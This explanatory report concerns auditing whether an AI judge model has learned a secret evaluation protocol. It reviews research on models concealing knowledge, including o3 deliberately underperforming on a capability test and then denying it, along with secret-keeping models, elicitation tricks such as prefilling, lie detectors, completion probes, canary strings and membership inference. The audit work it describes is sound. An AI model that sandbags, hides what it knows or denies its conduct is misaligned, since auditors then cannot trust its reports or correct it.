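Developers train chat models to refuse some requests and hedge on others, and the models can end up doing this where the developers didn't intend it. A judge model that has learned to keep its instructions confidential might deny knowing any checking rules, including some it read in pretraining.

What a model says about itself can also depend on the chat format. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models say about their own consciousness, tracked such statements through 66 checkpoints of two pretraining runs and three later stages of training. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the finished models lost most of their trained self-description and behaved much more like models that had only been pretrained. "I'm not familiar with that protocol" could also be a trained response that depends on the chat format, though the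 study didn't test this.

The best evidence from released models comes from political censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often refused, changed the subject or gave false answers, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge.

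The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Across ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain the facts, so the model must already have known them.

Two methods that need no training also worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. In one, the researchers dropped the chat format and had the model continue plain text. In the other, they filled the prompt with earlier questions and truthful answers. Much of the second method's gain came from including any conversation in the prompt, truthful or not, so it may work mainly by disrupting the model's tendency to censor.

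No method removed all the false answers. The 26% figure overstates the problem for censored topics in general, because the researchers chose questions that a Qwen3 model had answered badly.

### Concealment

A judge might also hide its knowledge of the protocol, because someone trained it to or for its own reasons. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case, documented by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test of dangerous capabilities and then denied it when asked. o3 denied its own conduct, not knowledge of a document, but a judge with something to gain from hiding what it knew about a check could deny that too.

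More capable models won't necessarily be more candid. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty (whether a model says what it believes) separately from accuracy (whether its beliefs are right). It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can study concealment by creating it. Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

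- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word itself doesn't appear in their training data, so they have to infer it.
- The Secret Side Constraint model receives a question along with an instruction in Base64, a simple encoding. It follows the instruction, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it.
- The User Gender models answer as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but claim to have no information about the user's gender.

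The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as an ordinary model with the secret in its prompt.

A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it from a single exchange, with one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. In the harder set of tests, the prompts were direct demands for the secret, and the models usually refused. The researchers then used several methods to give the auditor extra help.

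Some of these methods used only text. In *prefilling*, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In *user persona sampling*, they had the model write the user's next message, because it might have learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. A third method filled the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing secrets.

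Other methods used the model's internal activations. The *logit lens* converts activations at a middle layer into the words the model would predict from that point. Another method identified the vocabulary items closest to those activations. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into separate features, gave the auditor either words or short descriptions of the active features. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the activations, in case this disrupted the concealment.

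The auditor's average scores, out of 100, were as follows:

| What the auditor received | Taboo | Secret Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reply with a supplied beginning | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User's message, written by the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |
| Best method for reading activations | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Reply after examples of leaked secrets | 2 | 18 | 56 |
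| Reply with noise in the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |

Guessing would score 50 in the User Gender column. The Secret Side Constraint scores measure how close the best of five guesses came to the hidden instruction.

In those two families, a line or two of text was enough to get past the denial. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models. The researchers attributed this to training that strongly suppressed the secret English word. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better.

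Reading activations helped the auditor less when the prompts were demands for the secret, partly because a model can refuse without representing the secret in its activations. When the prompts were requests for hints, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate on the Taboo models from 42% to 84%.

The secrets in these experiments were simple, and each model learned to keep its secret in a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues point out that secrets acquired over many stages of training may be more spread out inside a model and harder to extract. They also acknowledge that a person might have uncovered these secrets through a longer conversation.

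The models may also not have fully learned their secrets. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested the User Gender models on unfamiliar kinds of question in *Did you lie?*, the version meant to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

The best technique in one setting can also fail in another. Having the model write the user's message was the most effective method here, but Casademunt and colleagues found that it made the censored Qwen3 models less truthful than ordinary questioning did. If an auditor tries this method on a judge and it reveals no knowledge of the protocol, the judge may still know it.

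Prefilling creates a risk of false positives in a real audit, because a model that has no secret will still finish the sentence "My secret is:" with something. Cywiński and colleagues knew that each model had a secret, but an auditor doesn't know whether a judge has one, so they would need to try the same opening on decoys too.

### Honesty training and lie detectors

One response is to make the model more honest before asking what it knows. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested this in five settings where Claude models gave false answers or hid what they knew. They fine-tuned the models on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, which raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%.

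If 35% of judges that knew the protocol still denied it after such treatment, a denial would lower a 30% estimate to about 14%. That is better than 21%, but a real audit could easily do worse. Progress was weakest on a model with a hidden objective, where honesty fine-tuning reached only 36%. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much that model knew about its own goal, so it is fairly similar to a judge whose knowledge of a protocol is uncertain.

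Another response is to ask the judge and then test whether its answer is a lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models that revealed a hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. On the specially trained models, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

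A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They did this to confirm that the model held the belief, but a judge may not write down what it knows.

Training a model to recognise its own lies has had mixed results. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to answer the question "did you lie?", and its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training.

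The result for the larger model is encouraging, but it partly depends on what counts as a lie, since about a quarter of the labels changed when the researchers had GPT-5 review them. Models also told most of these lies under pressure from a prompt. A judge that learned in training to hide a protocol might also have learned to defend the denial.

Even a perfect lie detector would pass a judge that sincerely but wrongly denies knowing the protocol. Suppose that 20 percentage points of the 60% false-denial rate come from concealment and 40 from failed recall or poor self-knowledge. If the detector caught every case of concealment, a denial that passed it would still leave the estimated probability that the judge knows the protocol at about 15%.

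### Training models to report what they learned

Confession-style training could in principle help with sincere mistakes too. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known unusual behaviour, and then trained a single add-on that gets any of these versions to describe its behaviour. The main test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. Given ten guesses per model, an AI auditor using the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

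The add-on would probably do less well on a protocol from pretraining, because that knowledge would already be in the original model. When researchers put a hidden behaviour into a model after training the add-on, 22% to 26% of its reports mentioned the behaviour, compared with only 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the original model.

Another test by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that the add-on brings out what a model does more readily than what it has read. They applied it to models that would answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Its reports included the willingness to answer but never the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages during training. A judge's knowledge of a protocol may be more like the cipher's name than the willingness to answer.

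Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they can justify claims such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't hold a certain belief. They consider the strong hope well out of reach of current methods.

Going by the table at the start of this section, an auditor who starts with a 30% probability that the judge knows the protocol can lower it to 5% after a denial only if no more than about 12% of judges that know the protocol would still deny it. A developer could test this by teaching each of 25 judges a different secret protocol and then applying the honesty method. If none of them denied knowing its protocol, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate of false denials was below 12%, provided the judges resembled the one in the audit.

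That last condition is hard to meet because the test judges would have to learn their protocols by the same route as the suspected leak, whether in pretraining or later, and some would need training to conceal them. The developer would also have to try the honesty method on judges that didn't know the protocol, to measure how often it led them to claim that they did.

Using a lie detector in training could make it less reliable as a test. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that models trained against a detector can become honest or learn to evade it, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. A developer who has trained a judge this way should keep a different detector for the audit.

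### When a judge claims to know

A claim to know the protocol can also be wrong. With the figures from the start of this section, such a claim would raise the estimated probability that the judge knows the protocol from 30% to 77%, because only 5% of judges that don't know it would claim to. But methods that encourage models to confess also produce false confessions.

Shenoy and colleagues found that their add-on described deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. In the work on censored models, asking Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether its last answer contained anything false produced more confessions after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

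Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They had the model write the user's next message, and treated any objection to the solution as an admission that it was wrong. The model wrote objections after 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its correct ones. If judges claimed to know a protocol at those rates, a claim would raise the estimated probability that a judge knows it from 30% to only about 45%.

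The auditor should therefore follow a claim with a request for the protocol's numbers, and ask about some decoys in the same way.

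## Completion probes and planted strings

An auditor can also use a *completion probe*, giving the judge the start of a passage from the protocol and checking whether it continues as the original does. A judge that would deny knowing the protocol if asked may still complete the passage, because it can do so without knowing where the words came from.

### The basic probe

The auditor first chooses a passage containing a detail that nobody could guess. They give the judge the first *k* tokens (the prefix), let it write what follows, and compare the result with the true ending (the suffix). Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used 50 tokens for each part, and other researchers have used prefixes of 32 to 500 tokens. In the example protocol, the prefix could stop just before "more than 3 of 50 planted items" in the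 sentence about withdrawing a judge.

The prefix must not contain the answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show why in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. In a deliberately extreme test, they asked the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages that were already in its prompt. It repeated passages from its training data and passages it had never seen at the same rate, so its success was not evidence of memorisation. An auditor could make a similar but less obvious mistake by including the protocol's summary in the prefix, if the summary gives the limit of 3 in 50.

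A judge is usually a chat model, so it may reply to the prefix instead of continuing it. The auditor can avoid this by prefilling the judge's reply or dropping the chat format, as researchers did with the secret-keeping and censored models. The prompt contains the protocol's actual wording, so the auditor should run the probe only where nobody else can log it.

Released chat models can recite long passages from their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim blocks of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that ran to 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 821 from GPT-4.1. These results may not carry over to a leaked protocol, which might appear in training data only once, while a famous novel probably appears many times.

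### One try or many

Researchers often run the probe with *greedy decoding*, which always selects the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. The passage counts as extracted if that output matches the suffix exactly.

A single attempt with greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorised. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B, an open model, gave the highest probability to the correct token for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. If the model had picked the correct token there, it would have completed the suffix without another error. When it sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

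Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction over repeated tries. A passage is extractable in *n* tries with probability *p* if the chance of at least one exact match in *n* tries is *p* or more. If a single try succeeds with probability *q*, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the condition is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* ≥ *p*, or equivalently *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

An auditor who wants a 90% chance of seeing the passage needs 14 tries if *q* is 16.2% and about 2,300 if *q* is 0.1%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a simpler rule that counts a passage as extracted if *q* itself reaches a chosen minimum.

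An auditor who can see token probabilities can calculate *q* without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. If only the text is visible, the auditor has to sample repeatedly, and 100 failures in a row show only that *q* is probably below about 3%.

The share of text counted as memorised depends heavily on the definition used. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the maximum over any number of tries was 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

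### Scoring the continuation

Requiring an exact match is too strict for most purposes, since a judge that changes one comma has still recited the passage. A common alternative is edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Researchers often convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1, and treat anything above 0.9 as memorised.

Edit distance can also miss obvious recitation. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Because developers introduce those markers late in training, the model tended to produce text like the training examples from that stage. One output repeated a maths question from the training data, with the same working and correct answer but different wrong options. Its edit similarity to the original was 0.699,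 below the usual threshold for a match.

Barbero and colleagues preferred to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The two questions had an embedding similarity of 0.986. The researchers estimate that string matching would have undercounted the recoverable data by a factor of at least ten.

For a protocol, though, embeddings may have the opposite fault. The differences that the embedding score almost ignored in the maths question were numbers, and a protocol's numbers are exactly what the auditor cares about. Suppose the judge continues the sentence about withdrawal in one of three ways:

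| Continuation | Words matching the original, out of 7 | Is the limit right? |
|---|---|---|
| more than 3 of 50 planted items | 7 | Yes |
| more than 5 of 40 planted items | 5 | No |
| at least four hidden patches in every fifty | 0 | Yes |

The second answer looks much more like the original than the third, but only the third gives the correct rule. The auditor should therefore record whether the numbers are right separately from how closely the wording matches.

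Token probabilities need similar care. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained a model on 20 texts that each contained a random code, then trained it further on unrelated data and checked whether it still remembered the codes. Their main score averaged over the first 20 tokens of each text, but the code ran from the 12th token to the 24th. In one experiment the score hardly moved, although the share of codes the model could recite fell from 100% to 88%. The damage was in the last token of the code, which the score didn't cover.

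In another experiment, the score changed even though the model could still recite every code. About 99% of the change came from the ordinary words before the code. Fan and colleagues recommend scoring the entire secret on its own, sampling at least four outputs, and comparing the result with decoys. Their evidence comes from one model, and three of the 20 codes accounted for the drop to 88%, so it shows how a score can mislead but not how often. The numbers 3 and 50 are a small part of the sentence about withdrawal, so an average over the whole sentence would mostly measure how well the judge predicts ordinary English.

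### Canary strings

A developer can largely rule out guessing by planting an unguessable string, called a canary, in the document. A canary often contains 32 random hexadecimal digits, each of which has 16 possible values. The chance of guessing all of them in one try is 16^−32, or about 3 in 10^39, and even a billion tries would raise it only to about 3 in 10^30. A model that produces the string must therefore have encountered it in training, in its prompt or through a search tool. If the auditor turns off the tools and keeps the string out of the prompt, it must have come from training.

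The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models published in 2022. Its creators put the same string in every file and asked developers to exclude any document containing it from training data. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output this string. Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it too, as could GPT-4 and some earlier Claude models.

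The post on Gemini concludes that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but the string alone can't establish that. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't filter on canary strings and instead removes text that contains benchmark questions, with or without a canary. Google could therefore remove the benchmark's questions and still keep a blog post that quotes the string. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* draws the narrower conclusion that Google isn't filtering out the string aggressively enough, since the string can appear in other posts.

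Many documents contain BIG-bench's canary string, because other benchmarks built their own canaries by adding to it and some writers put it in posts about evaluation. If a model reproduces the string, at least one of these documents got into its training data, but this doesn't show which one, or whether the model learned any of the benchmark's answers. It is harder to explain why Opus 4.5 reproduces the string, because Anthropic's public statements suggest that it filters out documents containing canaries.

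The developer of a secret protocol can avoid much of this ambiguity by putting a new string in that document and never quoting it elsewhere. It could also put a different string in each recipient's copy, so that any string a judge produced would identify the leaked copy. Random variants of this kind also allow a statistical test of membership. None of this helps if somebody describes the rules in a forum comment, because the comment won't include the string.

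A judge can also train on a canary and not remember it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tasks such as rewriting emails, where the correct reply ended with a four-digit code. When the email in the prompt also contained the code, the models learned to copy it. They couldn't recall it once the researchers removed it from the prompt, even if they had trained on the example many times. When the researchers hid the prompt's copy of the code during training, so that the models had to predict it from the rest of the email, the models could learn to recall it reliably.

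This could matter a great deal if a developer fine-tunes a judge on prompts that include the two-page protocol, but trains it only to produce the right verdicts. The judge might learn to apply the rules and still be unable to complete a line of the document, because it was never trained to predict that text. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested codes rather than rules, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

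They also found that what a model remembers depends on the other canaries in the training data. Qwen3-1.7B showed signs of remembering codes from examples it had seen twice when the data also included examples repeated up to 64 times, but not when every example appeared only twice. A developer who plants many canaries to learn how well a judge remembers documents may therefore overestimate its memory for a single leaked page. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn that low extraction in one set-up isn't enough evidence of low risk in another.

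### The Claude character document

The closest real case to a memorised protocol is a document describing the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Richard Weiss recovered a version of it from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss was trying to extract the model's system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, on the day the model was released. Some of the model's answers included a section called "soul_overview".

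Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections of their system messages, so he regenerated the response 10 times. The only difference he saw was a missing parenthetical. This is much stronger evidence than ten matching answers to a short question, because small uncertainties compound over a long text. A model that gave each correct token a 99% probability would exactly reproduce a 1,000-token passage only about 4 times in 100,000. The document Weiss eventually recovered was about 14,000 tokens long.

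The output of Anthropic's consumer products varied too much for the rest of the work, so Weiss switched to prefilling the model's responses through the API. He had the model continue the same text many times in parallel, for instance 20 times with a limit of five tokens, and checked how often the continuations matched. This test is useful when the original text isn't available, because continuations should match more often when the model is reciting than when it is inventing.

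The 20 continuations differed in two places. After the apparent end of the document, they had nothing in common, as one would expect if the model had run out of text to recite. In the first sentence, the wording after "develop" also varied a lot, but this usually didn't affect the rest of the paragraph. A model's memory of a text can evidently be patchy, so an auditor who probes a single passage might choose one the model doesn't remember.

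Weiss also compared his version with another user's and found that some sections matched word for word, even though the two had started from different prompts. He acknowledged that he couldn't rule out a "consistent hallucination", because agreement shows that the model strongly favours one continuation, but not that the continuation is genuine. Running the same test on an invented document with an equally plausible title would have helped test for this.

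Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Willison and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* both report this. Askell added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

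Anthropic published a full version in January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as Weiss recovered. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the extra length doesn't show that Weiss missed more than half of it, and the published text is a poor standard for measuring how accurately the model recited the earlier version.

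The agreement test led to the right conclusion in this case, before anyone outside Anthropic could check it. But the conditions were favourable, because Anthropic deliberately trained the model on the document and may have repeated it many times. A protocol that reached a judge through one leaked page would probably leave a much weaker trace. The auditor has an advantage over Weiss, though, because the auditor already has the text. Weiss had to work out how the document began, and noted that finding any other internal document would require knowing its opening.

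### Comparing with text the judge hasn't seen

A model can complete many passages just because they are predictable. Cooper and colleagues measured this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly completed the last 10 tokens of 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. For comparable passages outside that data, the rate was about 1.84%, so an auditor who took every 10-token match as memorisation would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The phrase "more than 3 of 50 planted items" is about 10 tokens long.

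Their remedy is to run the same probe on similar passages that the model can't have seen, which for a protocol means passages from decoys. If *m* of *N* decoy passages score at least as high as the real passage, the chance that a passage the judge hasn't seen would score that high is at most (*m* + 1) / (*N* + 1). With 99 decoy passages, one of which scores as high as the real one, that chance is at most 2%. This bound applies to a single passage, so an auditor who tests 50 passages at the 2% level should expect about one false alarm.

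The guarantee also depends on how well the decoys match the real text. Hayes and colleagues checked their Enron results against 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia hadn't trained on. After 500,000 tries, they could extract 4.4% of the Enron emails with 90% probability, compared with 0.3% of the spam. The gap is reassuring, but some of it could reflect differences in how predictable spam and office email are. Closely matched decoys would make a fairer comparison.

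A good comparison also lets an auditor with access to token probabilities detect memorised text that sampling would never reveal. For Llama 3.1 70B and a set of books, Cooper and colleagues calculated how probable a 50-token suffix had to be before predictability could no longer explain it. The thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. A suffix with a probability of 10^−27 would never appear in practice, but it still corresponds to an average probability of about 29% for each correct token, which is high for text the model has never seen.

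A high completion score can be mistaken for evidence of memorisation. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients and had it reconstruct a section of each history from the events before it. Giving the model more of the history improved its reconstructions even for patients it had never seen, because illnesses and treatments follow common patterns. With the longest histories, accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for patients in the training data.

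A longer prefix from the protocol could have the same effect. After reading a page about planted items and second graders, a judge can make a decent guess at what follows, even if it has never seen the document. Each decoy should therefore have a prefix of the same length that explains as much about the scheme.

Stibbe and colleagues also trained a version of the model on histories that each ended with a random A or B, which no medical knowledge could predict. The AUC for recovering these labels was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for the others, so the model had memorised only a little. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they trained another model on only 1,000 patients until it had almost memorised them, and the AUC rose to 1.000. An audit of a judge needs a similar check. If the probe finds nothing in a copy that the auditor has deliberately trained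 on a decoy, a negative result on the real protocol is very weak evidence that the judge hasn't memorised it.

### Completing text that wasn't in the training data

Even a long, exact completion doesn't prove that the original document was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could still complete about 1%.

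Creativity does not explain these completions. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of the passages and found near-copies of every one. As the filter became stricter, the remaining passages were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second experiment, the researchers took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could write out the original exactly, though it had never trained on an intact copy.

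Liu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to define what counts as being in the training data. Cooper and colleagues argue that such results are no reason to distrust extraction, because a model trained on a near-copy has effectively seen the text. Their view seems more useful for an audit. If fifty slightly edited copies of the protocol are on the web, the protocol has leaked, even if the original is not among them. The developer should still know about the experiments, because a search of the training data for the exact document could find nothing even though the judge can recite it.

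### Being able to recite and tending to

A completion probe tests how much a model can recite when someone tries to make it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares this capability with propensity, which is how much a model recites when nobody is trying to extract anything. Its framework, PropMe, runs the same model on the openings of training documents and on prompts that contain no training text, then searches the full training data for matches.

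The models' propensity to recite training text depended heavily on the prompt. Three open models produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim text when prompted with the openings of training documents as when prompted with ordinary sentences. But with no prompt, they recited about as much text as they did with those openings, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and training data. Most of that text was licences, code and templates, which appear repeatedly in the data.

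Barmina and colleagues calculate a score by dividing the amount recited without an attack by the total recited with and without one. A score of 0.5 means the two amounts are equal. With ordinary sentences, an attack that multiplies the amount recited by 4 gives a score of 0.2, and one that multiplies it by 57 gives about 0.02. OLMo 3 32B, with no prompt, scores about 0.74. The score doesn't measure how much a model recites overall, so an auditor also needs the two amounts.

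These models came straight from pretraining and were not judges, but the distinction also applies to judges. A developer could read a year of a judge's verdicts without finding any of the protocol, even if a probe could extract the whole document. Letting the judge write freely with no prompt is also unlikely to help much, because it is more likely to reproduce licences that appeared thousands of times in its training data than a short document that appeared once.

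### Knowing the rules without the wording

A judge that fails the probe may still have been trained on the document. If judges memorised a leaked protocol about as well as Pythia 12B memorised the Enron emails, the probe would detect the protocol about 16% of the time, even with unlimited tries. An auditor who began with a 30% estimate that the document was in the training data could lower that estimate only to about 26% after the judge failed the probe. Testing many passages would help, but a two-page document doesn't contain many.

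Failing a completion probe is even weaker evidence about whether the judge knows the rules. A judge that learned the rate and the limit from dozens of paraphrases in forum comments could know them better than one that had read the original once, and still be unable to continue any of the document's sentences word for word.

The auditor can detect some of this knowledge by accepting a paraphrase as a correct continuation, but the prefix still uses the document's wording, which the judge may not associate with the rule. The auditor can also write several prefixes of their own, such as "Alder drops a judge once it has missed", and check whether the right numbers follow more often than they do for decoys.

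## Estimating whether the protocol's text was in the training data

Training a judge on the protocol's text usually raises the probability the judge assigns to that text, even if the judge can't recite it. Auditors who can't search the training data can test for this with *membership inference*. They calculate a score from the judge's behaviour on the text, and conclude that the text was in the training data if the score passes a threshold.

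The method comes from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between its training data and new inputs. They showed that predictions from classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could reveal whether a record had been in the training data. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where even the presence of someone's record is sensitive.

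### From probabilities to a score

The *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, so it is close to 0 when the model was almost certain of the token and grows as the probability falls. The simplest membership score is the average loss over all *N* tokens of the text:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A low average suggests that the text was in the training data.

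Another score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Wu and Cao (2025) explain in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, that text from outside the training data is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns low probabilities. A score closer to zero therefore suggests that the text was in the training data.

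The example below uses the sentence "Alder hides one planted item in every twenty" and treats each word as one token. The probabilities are invented. The reference model is an older one whose training ended before anyone wrote the protocol.

| Word | Judge's probability | Judge's loss | Reference model's probability | Reference model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
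| hides | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| one | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| planted | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| item | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| every | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| twenty | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The judge's losses add up to about 16.8, so its average loss is 2.10. For Min-25%, the auditor takes the two least probable words, "Alder" and "hides", and averages their log-probabilities, −4.61 and −3.22, to get −3.91. If the thresholds were 2.5 for the average loss and −4.2 for Min-25%, both scores would indicate membership.

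Neither number means much without a comparison, because some sentences are easy to predict. "The judge reads the patch" might get an average loss below 2 from a model that has never trained on it. The auditor can allow for this by subtracting the judge's average loss from the reference model's:

*R* = *L*(reference) − *L*(judge)

Here *R* is 2.59 − 2.10, or 0.49, which means the judge assigns the whole sentence 50 times the probability that the reference model does. Most of the difference comes from "planted" and "twenty", as we would expect if the judge had been trained on text about Alder. Min-25% left out both words.

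A reference model is useful only if it hasn't trained on the protocol's text, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) points out that this is hard to establish. A model older than the protocol avoids this problem, but a newer judge will probably predict most text better than the old model does. The auditor should therefore check whether *R* is larger for the protocol than for decoys.

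The auditor has to give the judge the protocol's full text to get these scores, so the same precaution against logging applies as for completion probes.

### Accuracy on pretraining data

Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to find the limit of these tests. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of examples, so each example was in the training data of some models and not others. For each example, they used 128 reference models to estimate the loss to expect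 with and without training on it, then checked which estimate better fitted the target model's loss.

This is far more information than an auditor could get about a large judge, because nobody will train 128 versions of it. Even so, AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models trained in the usual way, going through the data once. It didn't rise steadily with size either:

| Parameters in the model | AUC |
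|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Repetition made the test work better. When a 140-million-parameter model was trained on its data ten times, AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Examples from late in training were also easier to detect than early ones. A protocol that appeared once, near the start of a judge's pretraining, would be among the hardest to detect.

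Two benchmarks from 2026 tested cheaper methods on models that other people had trained. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., June 2026) relied on the fact that developers shuffle training data, so the text a model trains on just before a checkpoint should resemble the text that comes just after it. The benchmark measured how well six tests could tell the two apart using the model at that checkpoint. On Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above guessing. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very weak signal, but not one strong enough to be much use to an auditor.

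The October results are slightly better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, after matching the texts from inside and outside the training data for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. Two tests reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest of the 18, only adjusts a text's loss for how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. On pretraining data, no test that worked without labelled examples averaged more than 0.61.

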